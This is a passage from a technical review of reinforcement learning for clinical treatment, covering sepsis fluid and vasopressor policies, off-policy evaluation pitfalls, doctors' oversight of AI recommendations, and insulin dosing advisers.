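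Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe choices. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079, and the version retrained with a penalty would have made 18,929. Festor and colleagues correctly describe this as a 12% reduction compared with clinicians, but that figure overstates the penalty's effect because the original policy would already have made 1,410 fewer unsafe choices than clinicians. Retraining removed another 1,150, or about 6% of the original policy's total.

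One likely reason so many remain is that the program recommends the same dose to everyone in a state, which is a group of similar patients. If some patients in the group have a pressure of 50 and others 60, the penalty applies to only some of them, so the best dose for the group may still be unsafe for some patients. A direct rule that blocks the dose whenever pressure is below 55 would avoid this problem.

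The original policy did better than the clinicians on three of the four hazards in the table. The difference on the third hazard listed was not statistically significant. The significance test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patients, so it probably overstates the certainty of the other three results.

The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90 after retraining. The new score also subtracts the penalties, so the two figures are hard to compare, and the drop doesn't mean that more patients would die. The effect of the extra caution on survival is unknown.

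### Limits from guidelines and blood tests

Liang and colleagues instead set an explicit limit on how often the policy may break treatment rules. They used 15,415 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour blocks, and nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The rules are based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, an international treatment guideline. They forbid, for example, giving a high dose of vasopressor before the patient has had enough fluid, or continuing heavy fluids after the patient has stabilised. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit, which allows the policy to break the rules in up to 10% of decisions.

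They trained policies on measurements alone and on measurements combined with clinical notes:

| Policy | Guideline violations | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7.9% | 0.528 |
| Measurements only, no limit | 18.2% | 0.591 |
| Measurements only, with limit | 7.8% | 0.582 |
| Measurements and notes, no limit | 13.1% | 0.679 |
| Measurements and notes, with limit | 5.3% | 0.662 |

Without a limit, the policy trained on measurements broke the guidelines more than twice as often as clinicians did, even though its training method keeps it close to their decisions. Giving more weight to doses that were associated with survival was enough to make it depart from the guidelines.

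The limit and the notes both contributed to the fall in violations from 18.2% to 5.3%. The limit cut violations by more than half, with or without the notes. The notes alone reduced them from 18.2% to 13.1%. Adding the limit lowered estimated value only slightly, by 0.009 without the notes and 0.017 with them.

The 10% limit is looser than the clinicians' own rate of 7.9%, so a policy could meet it and still break the guidelines more often than the clinicians do. Both constrained policies stayed below the limit, but a hospital that wanted to be sure of matching current practice would need to set a lower one.

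A limit can also apply to the patient's condition rather than the dose. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) set a maximum for blood lactate, which rises when tissues do not get enough blood. They wanted the limit to hold between checks as well as during them.

The policy chooses both the dose and the time of the next check. At each check, it must leave a margin for how much the patient's condition could change before the next one. If the lactate limit is 8.5 and lactate could rise by 1.5 in the meantime, the reading has to be 7.0 or lower. In the theory, this margin depends on the patient's state and the length of the wait. The experiments used a single fixed margin because a varying margin made training unstable.

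The team trained and tested the policies mainly in a simulator built from the records of one representative patient, with up to eight treatment intervals. Constrained policy optimisation with flexible timing scored as safe in all 500 test runs. With equally spaced checks, the same algorithm scored as safe in only 0.6% of runs. The better of two algorithms with flexible timing but no constraint scored as safe in 25.8%. The safety score covers only the period after the first 20 hours.

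The lactate limit is the weakest part of the study. It was 8.5 millimoles per litre, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors consider anything above 2 abnormal and that a level above 4 is associated with a much higher risk of death. Lactate averaged 6.23 in the runs that all scored as safe, so a policy can stay within the limit and still leave the patient in a condition that would alarm an intensive care doctor. Wang and colleagues recommend trying other thresholds and consulting critical care specialists.

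### Avoiding states with no way back

The methods described so far look for the best treatment and then restrict the choice. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) argue that hospital records are too limited to show the best treatment, but may contain enough bad outcomes to show which treatments to avoid. They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows.

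The program learns two values for each treatment. The first, $Q_D$, comes from a reward of −1 for death and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A patient's return is then −1 or 0, so $-Q_D$ is the probability of death if every later treatment is the best available. The second value, $Q_R$, comes from a reward of +1 for recovery and serves as a check on the first.

The first value gives a limit on how often a policy may choose a treatment:

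$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment carries at least an 80% risk of death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule works only while some reasonably safe treatment remains. If all 25 treatments carry a 98% risk, the policy may choose each one at most 2% of the time. Those limits add up to only 50%, but the probabilities of choosing each treatment must add up to 100%, so no policy can satisfy the rule and the program can only raise an alarm.

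The program raises a red flag when the median $Q_D$ across all 25 treatments is below −0.25 and the median $Q_R$ is below 0.75. Fatemi and colleagues chose these thresholds to limit both missed cases and false alarms, and used the median because the highest estimate is often wrong. Taken literally, a $Q_D$ of −0.25 means a 25% risk of death, far from a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating a red flag as proof that a patient is beyond saving.

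The team trained the program on MIMIC-III and tested it on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. It identified 2.7% of the patients who died as having entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before the end of their records, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Survivors far outnumbered the patients who died, so if both percentages apply to the whole test group, the program flagged about eight patients correctly and five wrongly. Red flags that lasted more than eight hours were more informative, occurring in 32.6% of the patients who died and 0.5% of survivors.

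Fatemi and colleagues also examined 151 patients around the time of their first flag. The estimated values began to worsen four to eight hours earlier, and the treatments doctors gave had lower estimated values than the five best of the 25. The authors conclude that better treatments were available. They also take the similar severity scores of survivors and non-survivors beforehand as evidence that the two groups did not differ at that point. But similar scores can't rule out a difference that nobody recorded, and the conclusion that better treatments were available relies on the same learned estimates that raised the flags.

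The study treats the last entry in the record of a patient who died as the time of death, but the patient may have asked to stop treatment at that point. Some apparent dead-ends may therefore reflect a decision to stop treatment rather than a condition that treatment could no longer reverse.

Killian and colleagues extended the method with distributional learning, CVaR and the conservative penalty. Their program issues a warning if the median CVaR across treatments is too low. They tested it on the records of 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, divided into one-hour blocks. Warnings came about ten hours earlier on average than with the original method.

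Some of that gain comes from a more sensitive alarm, which also flagged survivors earlier. Death is a yes-or-no outcome, so with exact estimates the average loss in the worst 10% of cases is ten times the probability of death, up to a maximum of 1. A 5% risk becomes 0.5, and any risk of 10% or more becomes 1. Using this average flags patients sooner but can't rank them any better than the probability of death does.

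The method did separate the two groups better, however. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original scored 0.663. Adding only the conservative penalty raised the score to 0.769, adding only the distribution raised it to 0.774, and adding both raised it to 0.791. The penalty alone gave most of the full method's improvement. These scores measure how well the program predicts deaths, and Killian and colleagues do not claim that avoiding a flagged treatment would prevent a death.

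### What the records leave out

Treatment decisions that look hazardous in hospital records are not always mistakes. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated when the patient had less organ failure and lower lactate. They suggest that doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low reading because the patient was otherwise fairly well. Some patients were probably near the end of life, with no plan for further treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Doctors also use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high on purpose after some brain haemorrhages.

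Because these reasons are missing, the count of clinicians' unsafe choices is too high, which makes the program look safer by comparison. During training, the penalty also discourages treatment that was right for a particular patient. Excluding more patients would help only if the database showed which ones to exclude.

Other information never reaches the record in a usable form. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid loss that no device measures. A program working from an incomplete fluid balance might recommend more fluid for a patient who a doctor can see already has too much. A doctor may also dismiss a wildly abnormal blood test result as a probable laboratory error, while the program treats it as accurate.

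Clinical notes supply some of this missing information, which may be why adding them reduced guideline violations in the study by Liang and colleagues. Their program also learns from patterns in testing and note-writing, because staff test sicker patients more often and write more about them. But it still has no access to bedside conversations or examinations that nobody wrote down.

Habli and colleagues see a dilemma in the usual answer, that a doctor who knows these things will make the final decision. If doctors work out their own answer every time, the program adds little, but if they accept its advice without doing so, they are no longer an independent check.

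*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) measured how much the AI Clinician's recommendations change what doctors prescribe. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors prescribed for patients described on a computer screen. Compared with prescribing without the recommendation, seeing it shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour and the vasopressor dose by 0.05 µg/kg a minute. Seeing what other doctors had prescribed produced a smaller shift that was not statistically significant. Adding a simple explanation of which measurements had influenced the program made no substantial difference, and doctors who rated the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the advice.

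## Testing a treatment policy before any patient is treated

Before a hospital lets a learned policy advise on real patients, someone has to estimate how those patients would fare under it. Off-policy evaluation makes that estimate from records of what doctors did. Most of the benefits researchers claim for learned sepsis treatments are estimates of this kind.

### Counting some patients more than others

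Importance weighting gives some recorded patients more weight, so that the whole group resembles one that the new policy could have treated. Suppose 100 similar patients each needed a single dose. Doctors gave 80 of them a low dose, and 60 of those survived. They gave the other 20 a high dose, and 18 survived. A new policy would choose each dose half the time. Each low-dose patient then gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each high-dose patient gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The estimated survival rate is 82.5%, compared with 78% under the doctors:

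$$\frac{0.625 \times 60 + 2.5 \times 18}{100} = 0.825$$

When treatment involves many decisions, the weights multiply:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose, $\mu$ is the probability that doctors would give it, and $G_i$ is patient $i$'s return. Medical records don't include $\mu$, so researchers estimate it from how often doctors gave each dose to similar patients.

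A few very large weights can push this average to an impossible value, such as a survival rate of 130%. Weighted importance sampling prevents that by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, but this makes the estimate somewhat biased in small samples.

The effective sample size shows roughly how many equally weighted patients would give an estimate of the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

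The effective sample size is 64 for the policy that chooses each dose half the time. A policy that always gives the high dose has an estimated survival rate of 90%, but an effective sample size of only 20, because the 80 low-dose patients have a weight of zero.

### Why long treatments leave so little evidence

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), like the AI Clinician, uses a reward that comes only at the end of the patient's record, so a patient's outcome is evidence about the whole course of treatment. If the policy recommends exactly one dose in each state, that outcome counts toward the policy's evaluation only if doctors gave the recommended dose every time.

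Suppose each of the 17,083 patients in the AI Clinician's training data had 20 four-hour blocks of treatment, and doctors matched the policy with the same probability in each block:

| Chance of a match in each block | Patients expected to match throughout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.016 |
| 70% | 14 |
| 80% | 197 |
| 90% | about 2,080 |

At 50%, there is less than a 2% chance that even one patient matches throughout. If one did, that patient would have a weight of more than a million. If none did, the ordinary estimate would be zero regardless of the policy's true value, and the weighted importance sampling estimate would be undefined because the weights would sum to zero.

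In practice, some patients are more likely to match than others. A stable patient may get the same small dose for days, so doctors and the policy can agree many times in a row. Short stays are also more likely to match. With a 50% chance of agreement on each block of treatment, a patient with three blocks has a 12.5% chance of matching on all of them. The estimate may therefore rest mostly on mild or brief cases, while the hard decisions concern patients who stay ill for days.

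Shorter blocks can make this worse. The same 80 hours contain 80 one-hour decisions, and at 90% agreement only about four patients would match on all of them. Agreement might be higher with one-hour blocks, because doses often stay the same from one hour to the next, but it would have to be about 97.4% to produce 2,080 matches again. Some researchers soften the policy so that it occasionally gives other doses. This avoids weights of exactly zero, but the estimate then applies to the softened policy rather than the original.

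### Filling the gaps with a model

For a model-based estimate, researchers use the records to estimate how a patient's condition changes after each dose, then run the policy in the resulting model and average the returns. No single patient's whole treatment has to match the policy, because the model can combine the first day of one patient's treatment with the second day of another's. But where the policy gives a dose that doctors rarely gave in that state, the model's prediction is a guess based on few records.

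Fitted Q-evaluation skips the full model of the patient and estimates the policy's value directly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, used it to test a policy for steroid doses. The method repeats one calculation over the recorded decisions $D$:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma\, Q_k(s',\pi(s')) - f(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

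For each recorded decision, the program adds the immediate reward to its current estimate for the next state, assuming the policy chooses the next dose. It then fits a new function $f$ to those totals and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Unlike Q-learning, it uses the dose the policy would choose, even if another has a higher estimate. If the records contain no such dose in that state, a wrong estimate can persist through every round.

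A doubly robust estimate starts from a model's predictions and uses importance weights to correct them. For a single decision:

$$\hat V_{DR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat Q(s_i,\pi) + w_i\left(G_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$$

The term $\hat Q(s_i,\pi)$ is the model's prediction under the new policy. Suppose that policy always gives the high dose and the model wrongly predicts 80% survival. Of the 20 patients who received that dose, 90% survived, ten percentage points more than predicted. Each has a weight of 5, so together they raise the estimate by ten points, to 90%. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the prediction errors would have averaged zero, so the wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. The method therefore needs only the model or the weights to be right, not both.

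The doubly robust method corrects the model's estimate at each step of a long treatment, using the weight accumulated so far. If the policy allows only one dose per state, that weight becomes zero once a patient's care departs from the policy, and the corrections stop. The rest of the estimate comes from the model alone, so the method can't supply evidence that the records lack.

### When doctors know more than the record

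All these methods assume that the record contains everything that influenced both the dose and the outcome. Suppose 100 patients look identical in the database, but half need a vasopressor and the other half do worse with one. Doctors can tell the two groups apart at the bedside and treat each correctly, so 90% of each group survives, whereas only 60% would survive with the wrong choice. In the records, survival is 90% with the drug and 90% without it, so every method above would predict 90% survival if everybody received the drug, when the true figure would be 75%.

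The comparison with doctors has a related weakness. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) explains that the doctors' value is calculated as if they picked each dose at random from the doses they gave to patients in the same state. Real doctors choose doses for reasons. If they have better information than the program, their patients may do better than the program's would, even though the doctors' calculated value is lower.

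### Checking what a score would mean

Festor and colleagues' study of hazardous doses in sepsis treatment shows why the scale of the reward matters. They estimated a value of 99.5 for the original AI Clinician, 90 for the retrained version and 0 for clinicians, but they don't state in the main text how many points are added for survival or subtracted for death.

Suppose survival earns $R$ points and death costs $R$, with no discounting. A value of $V$ then implies a death rate of

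$$m = \frac{R - V}{2R}$$

If $R$ is 100, the original policy's score of 99.5 implies that one in 400 patients would die, while the clinicians' score of 0 implies that half their patients died. Adjusting fluids and vasopressors could not plausibly make that much difference. Discounting would make 99.5 even harder to explain, because survival after several steps would count for less than 100.

A larger reward would make the policy's implied death rate less extreme. With $R$ at 200, it is about 25%. But the clinicians' value of 0 implies that 50% of their patients died on any scale where survival and death have equal and opposite rewards, and that looks too high. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, reported hospital death rates of 28% to 43% in three databases of patients with septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. Festor and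 colleagues counted deaths up to 90 days after admission, which would raise the rate somewhat, but their patients had sepsis of all severities.

The original policy's uncertainty range is also odd. The researchers resampled their data 2,000 times to see how much each estimate varied. The middle half of the results ran from −1.5 to 0.6 for clinicians, but from 99.5 to 99.5 for the original policy. This may be because almost all the weight fell on patients who survived. Resampling those patients would again give survivors, so the range would be narrow even if there were only a few of them.

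Festor and colleagues did not assess the outcomes of safe and unsafe choices because, they say, it is difficult to estimate a policy's value from decisions made by someone else. Their counts of hazardous doses are more dependable than the value estimates, because counting what a policy recommends doesn't require guessing what would have happened next.

Researchers can also check whether a program's recommendations agree with treatment guidelines. Ren and Liao found that a treatment program called MedDT recommended less vasopressor as lactate rose, contrary to the guidelines. They argue that such audits should be a standard part of evaluation, because a program can fit the data well and still be unsafe.

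The values reported in the steroid study are even harder to reconcile with its reward. Zhang and colleagues gave 1 point for survival and −1 for death, and also tried small daily rewards for better organ function and lower glucose. The daily rewards could add at most 0.15 a day, or 1.05 over the seven days studied. Since 38.6% of patients died, the clinicians' average return could not exceed about 1.3, even with the maximum daily reward for every patient. But the reported values are 1.84 for clinicians and 1.94 for the policy. The program may have counted the survival reward more than once, or the estimates may have drifted upwards during fitting. Either way, the 0.10 difference between the policy and the clinicians can't be converted into lives saved.

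### A result that looks like a reason

An estimate with good support and a sensible scale can still get the order of events wrong. Shengpu Tang, Sonali Parbhoo, Jenna Wiens and Jiayu Yao reported in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 that most studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis, including their own earlier work, make this mistake. Emory University, where Tang works, attributes it to how researchers divide records into blocks of time.

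Take an invented patient and a block that runs from 08:00 to 12:00:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | Blood pressure is 52 |
| 09:00 | A doctor starts a vasopressor |
| 10:00 | Blood pressure is 66 |
| 11:00 | Blood pressure is 74 |
| 12:00 | The block ends, with an average pressure of 64 |
| 13:00 | The doctor reduces the dose |

The flawed method pairs the average of 64 with the vasopressor that the doctor started at 09:00. But nobody could have known that average until noon, and it includes two readings taken after treatment began. The program learns that doctors start a vasopressor when pressure is 64, but this doctor started it when pressure was 52 and reduced it after the average reached 64.

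Shifting the actions back one step in the data fixes this problem. The summary for 08:00 to 12:00 then goes with the dose given between 12:00 and 16:00, so the program learns from information that was available before the decision.

Tang and colleagues found the error in 80% of the sepsis papers they examined. They calculated that the resulting policies would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states, though not necessarily nearly half of patients, because some states are much more common than others. In simulations based on real clinical data, a policy trained with the error did not change the death rate. Correcting the error reduced deaths by 8% to 10%, but it is unclear from the university's account whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points. These results show how much the error can matter, but because the patients were simulated, they do not show that a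 corrected policy would save lives in a hospital.

Off-policy evaluation won't reveal the problem if the test data contain the same misalignment. Frost and colleagues found a similar weakness in their diabetes simulations. They warn that such results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too soon, and they recommend keeping the actual times of decisions.

Shifting the actions also leaves a smaller error. If the doctor changes the dose at 15:30 because of a reading at 15:00, the corrected data still pair that change with the summary of the period that ended at noon. The program no longer learns from measurements taken after the decision, but the information it has can be hours out of date.

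Longer blocks increase the risk of mistaking an effect of a dose for a reason for giving it. Zhang and colleagues used 24-hour blocks, and their description doesn't make clear whether each day's summary is paired with that day's steroid dose or the next day's. The summary includes blood glucose, which steroids raise. If it is paired with the same day's dose, a high glucose reading could be a result of the dose it is supposed to explain.

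### What a second database can check

Researchers often test a policy again on records from other hospitals. This can reveal that the policy has learned patterns specific to one hospital's practices, patients or record-keeping.

Zhang and colleagues trained their steroid policy on data from 3,070 patients in MIMIC-IV, then tested it without changes on data from 372 patients in eICU, a database covering many US hospitals. The eICU patients had more organ failure at the start, with a median score of 9, compared with 6 in MIMIC-IV. The policy's estimated advantage over clinicians was 0.11 in eICU, similar to the 0.10 in MIMIC-IV. It also recommended steroids less often than clinicians prescribed them, especially in eICU, where it recommended them for 22% of patients on the first day, compared with the 47% whom clinicians treated.

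But the test repeated most of the choices that could have made the original result wrong. It used the same reward, the same 24-hour blocks and the same evaluation method, including the values that are too high for the stated reward. The researchers also excluded patients who never received a steroid and those with fewer than three daily observations. A doctor deciding on a patient's first day whether to start steroids can't know whether either exclusion will apply, so the records can't show how the policy would do for everyone who might need that decision.

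Zhang and colleagues also found that patients with higher estimated returns survived more often. This shows that the estimates can distinguish patients with a good outlook from those with a poor one, but not that changing the dose would improve anyone's outlook.

The OVISS study by Kalimouttou and colleagues is a stronger example. They studied when to add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They trained the program on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to choose, for each one-hour block, whether to start vasopressin or wait. They tested the resulting rule on data from 628 other patients at those hospitals and 10,217 patients at 227 hospitals elsewhere.

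In the outside data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. The rule would also have started it earlier and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Patients whose treatment was similar to the rule's had lower odds of dying in hospital than patients whose treatment was different (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). In a group with a 40% death rate, that odds ratio would lower the rate to about 35%.

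Vasopressin use varied widely across the three outside databases, with clinicians starting it in nearly half the patients in one and about a fifth in another. The association with lower mortality was still consistent across all three, so something peculiar to one hospital is unlikely to explain it.

The results could still reflect a bias shared by all the hospitals. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, point out that the data omit the antibiotics patients received, their bacterial test results, and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. Prompt, well-organised care could include both early vasopressin and the right antibiotics. The antibiotics, rather than the vasopressin, might then explain the better survival in every database.

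The study's E-value is 1.46, meaning that a hidden factor associated with both vasopressin treatment and death by a ratio of 1.46 could explain the whole result. Murray and colleagues consider this only moderate protection. They also note that randomised trials have found at most a small effect of vasopressin on deaths, with a combined relative risk of 0.95 (range 0.87 to 1.04). Those trials did not test this rule, and some later analyses suggest that timing matters, so the trials don't rule out a larger benefit from starting early.

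The data also provide limited support for evaluating the rule. Of the 10,217 outside patients, at least 5,698 never received vasopressin even though the rule recommended it, so at most 44% can have had treatment that matched the rule throughout.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also used weighted importance sampling, and found that the rule's expected reward was 31 points higher than the clinicians'. Murray and colleagues report that this reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for lowering the norepinephrine dose. They warn that such small rewards can add up from hour to hour and outweigh a death. About 41% of the outside patients died, so preventing every death would raise the expected reward by only about 8 points, or about 16 if survival also earned 20 points. Most of the 31-point advantage must therefore come from blood pressure, lactate and the other short-term measures.

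A fixed threshold might work just as well as the learned policy, in which case a hospital would have little reason to install the policy. The study compared its program with rules such as waiting until the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 µg/kg a minute. Murray and colleagues object that this is later than current guidance suggests, and propose a threshold of 0.25 as a fairer comparison. The program's own median starting point was 0.20.

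Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician interviewed for CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, takes the study as evidence that patients do better when vasopressin starts early. She doesn't think it shows that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than doctors. Her claim about the program is more modest, but it still assumes that early vasopressin caused the better outcomes.

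### Relying on the doctor to stop a bad dose

A hospital might accept an uncertain policy if doctors could be trusted to reject its mistakes. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors would do so in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse.

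Each of 38 intensive care doctors saw six patients with sepsis. They prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, saw a recommendation on a screen, and could then change their prescription. They also decided whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. Four recommendations were safe and two were unsafe. The researchers wrote all six in advance, so the experiment tested the doctors and not a learned policy.

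Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the dose. The other six or so of the 76 unsafe recommendations went unchallenged.

False alarms would be more common in practice, because most recommendations would be safe. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, which is close to the share of hazardous choices that the retrained AI Clinician made on old records. If doctors behaved as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so more than nine in ten of those they stopped would be safe.

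Testing before treatment matters most for a policy meant to improve on current practice, because its useful recommendations and its mistakes will both sometimes look wrong to a doctor. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma".

Explanations did not seem to help doctors decide. The screen showed reasons for each recommendation, such as the measurements that had influenced it most. When the advice was unsafe, the 19 doctors whose eye movements were tracked looked at the screen more often, but no more often at the explanations. They also did not look significantly more often at the patient's chart or monitor.

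Colleagues can also weaken the safeguard. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, decided to stop the dose but then agreed to let it go ahead. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, so they may depend more on having someone to ask.

The conditions were favourable. The doctors had no time pressure or other patients to attend to, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on real patients. The unsafe doses were also extreme, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. A policy trained on misaligned records might instead recommend an ordinary dose a few hours too late. The experiment could not test whether doctors would notice that kind of error, because each doctor made only one round of decisions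 per patient.

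## Dosing drugs: from simulated patients to human trials

Insulin and anaesthetics act within minutes or hours, and a sensor can show whether the last dose was too large or too small. The AI Clinician's reward, by contrast, depended on whether a patient was alive 90 days later. Quick feedback is one reason some learned dosing policies have moved from tests on virtual patients to tests on hospital records and, in a few small studies, on people.

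### Mealtime insulin for virtual patients

UVA/Padova is the diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for testing before human trials. Its equations describe how the body absorbs a meal, how insulin enters the blood from under the skin and how insulin lowers glucose. It also includes models of a glucose sensor and a pump, and virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make insulin.

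Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the simulator to train a program that sets the insulin dose at each meal. The starting point is a standard calculator:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{\text{grams covered per unit}} + \frac{G - G_{\text{target}}}{\text{fall in glucose per unit}} - \text{insulin still active}$$

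Suppose a meal contains 60 grams of carbohydrate and one unit of insulin covers 10 grams, so the meal needs 6 units. The person's glucose is 160 mg/dL, which is 50 above the target of 110, and one unit lowers glucose by 50, so the correction adds 1 unit. One unit from an earlier injection is still active, so the calculator subtracts 1 and recommends 6 units.

The program multiplies each of the three terms in this sum by a factor between 0.2 and 2. If all three factors are 1, the dose is the same as the calculator's. The program sets the factors using recent sensor readings, the carbohydrate in the meal, the time, and the insulin still active.

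The reward is the average score of the sensor readings over the next five hours, or until the next meal if that comes sooner:

| Glucose, mg/dL | Score |
|---|---|
| 70 to 180 | 0.5 |
| Above 180, up to 300 | −0.8 |
| Above 300, up to 350 | −1 |
| 30 to below 70 | −1.5 |
| Below 30 or above 350 | −2 |

A low reading is therefore penalized almost twice as heavily as a moderately high one, but the penalty is the same for a reading of 35 as for a reading of 69. In an example from the paper, one dose keeps glucose in range 53.3% of the time and scores −0.107. Another keeps it in range 58.3% of the time but scores slightly worse, −0.112, because it causes some lows. Judging by the scores, those lows lasted about a tenth of the time.

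The program first trained on an average virtual patient, with random variation added to its multipliers, until its estimates settled. Zhu and colleagues then made a copy for each of 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents, switched off the random variation, and trained each copy further on its own patient. During this second stage, a safety rule kept the multipliers above 1 when glucose was high and below 1 when it was low.

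If the rule for low glucose applies to each multiplier separately, it can still allow a dose larger than the calculator recommends. Suppose the person in the earlier example has a glucose of 60. The calculator subtracts 1 unit for the low reading and 1 for the active insulin, and recommends 4. Multipliers of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 all satisfy the rule, but they shrink the subtractions more than the meal term and raise the dose to 5 units. A limit on the total dose would prevent this. Zhu and colleagues describe their rule as a simple one for simulation and suggest a more advanced constraint for real patients.

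Compared with the standard calculator, the program raised the average time in range from 74.1% to 80.9% in the virtual adults and from 54.9% to 61.6% in the adolescents, a gain of roughly an hour and a half a day. Both groups also had less low glucose. The adolescents still spent more than a third of their time out of range.

Gains in simulation can be much larger than this. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing*, a review of drug timing, lists a reinforcement learning study of type 1 diabetes in which the total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days to 6. The study's 30 subjects were almost certainly virtual, because 4,610 days is about 154 days of low glucose each.

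### What virtual patients leave out

The simulator's standard parts do not model exercise, illness or stress, all of which change how much insulin a person needs. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, explain that fat and protein can delay and prolong the rise in glucose after a meal, so two meals with the same amount of carbohydrate may need different patterns of insulin. The program by Zhu and colleagues receives only the carbohydrate figure, which the user has to enter.

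People often misjudge that figure or forget to enter it, and a mealtime adviser can't recommend a dose for a meal it has no record of. Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms that handle unannounced meals. Detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, fast-acting insulin then needs another 10 to 15 minutes to start working and an hour or two to reach its peak, so even a dose of the right size takes effect late.

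A simulator can also make a task look harder than it is. Ibrahim and colleagues found that meal detectors generally raised more false alarms in simulation than in people, so it is unsafe to assume that real results will be slightly worse than simulated ones by a predictable margin.

Beating a commercial pump that adjusts insulin automatically is a much harder test for a new controller than beating a mealtime calculator in simulation. These pumps are already supported by randomised trials, including 28 combined in an analysis that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite. Many researchers favour model predictive control, which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and picks the insulin dose that should keep it near the target. In one randomised crossover study, it kept glucose in range 74.4% of the time, against 63.7% for a simpler controller that reacts to past and present deviations from the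 target.

### Matching specialists after heart surgery

Hospital records reflect the illness, stress and irregular meals that a simulator omits. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy called GLUCOSE on the records of 5,228 patients in the MIMIC-IV database. It tested the policy on 920 other patients from MIMIC-IV and 649 from the multi-hospital eICU database.

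GLUCOSE recommends an insulin dose for each hour of the first day after surgery. Desman and colleagues limited it to 10 units an hour, which only 2.3% of the doses in MIMIC-IV exceeded, and left any larger dose to a doctor. They trained it with conservative Q-learning, which discourages doses that are rare in the training data, and distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the full spread of outcomes. A policy trained this way can still choose doses by their average outcome, and they describe no step that chooses a dose by its worst outcomes.

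The reward for a glucose reading $G$ after a dose of $a$ units is:

$$r = -0.001a^2 + \begin{cases} -1 & G < 70 \\ 3G/175 - 2.2 & 70 \le G < 140 \\ 0.2 & 140 \le G < 180 \\ 5.6 - 0.03G & 180 \le G < 220 \\ -1 & G \ge 220 \end{cases}$$

The first term discourages large doses only weakly, since even a 10-unit dose lowers the score by just 0.1. Readings between 140 and 180, the recommended range for critically ill patients, score highest. A reading of 110 scores −0.31 before the dose penalty, about the same as a reading of 197, although 110 is within the study's own range for good control, 70 to 180.

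This choice affects the comparison with doctors. The average glucose in the eICU group was 134.5, just below the range with the highest reward, so doctors could lose points for readings that count as good control in the study. The largest disagreements also occurred near 140. In those cases in the MIMIC-IV test group, doctors gave an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The lower dose may well be safer, but that judgment was built into the reward before training began.

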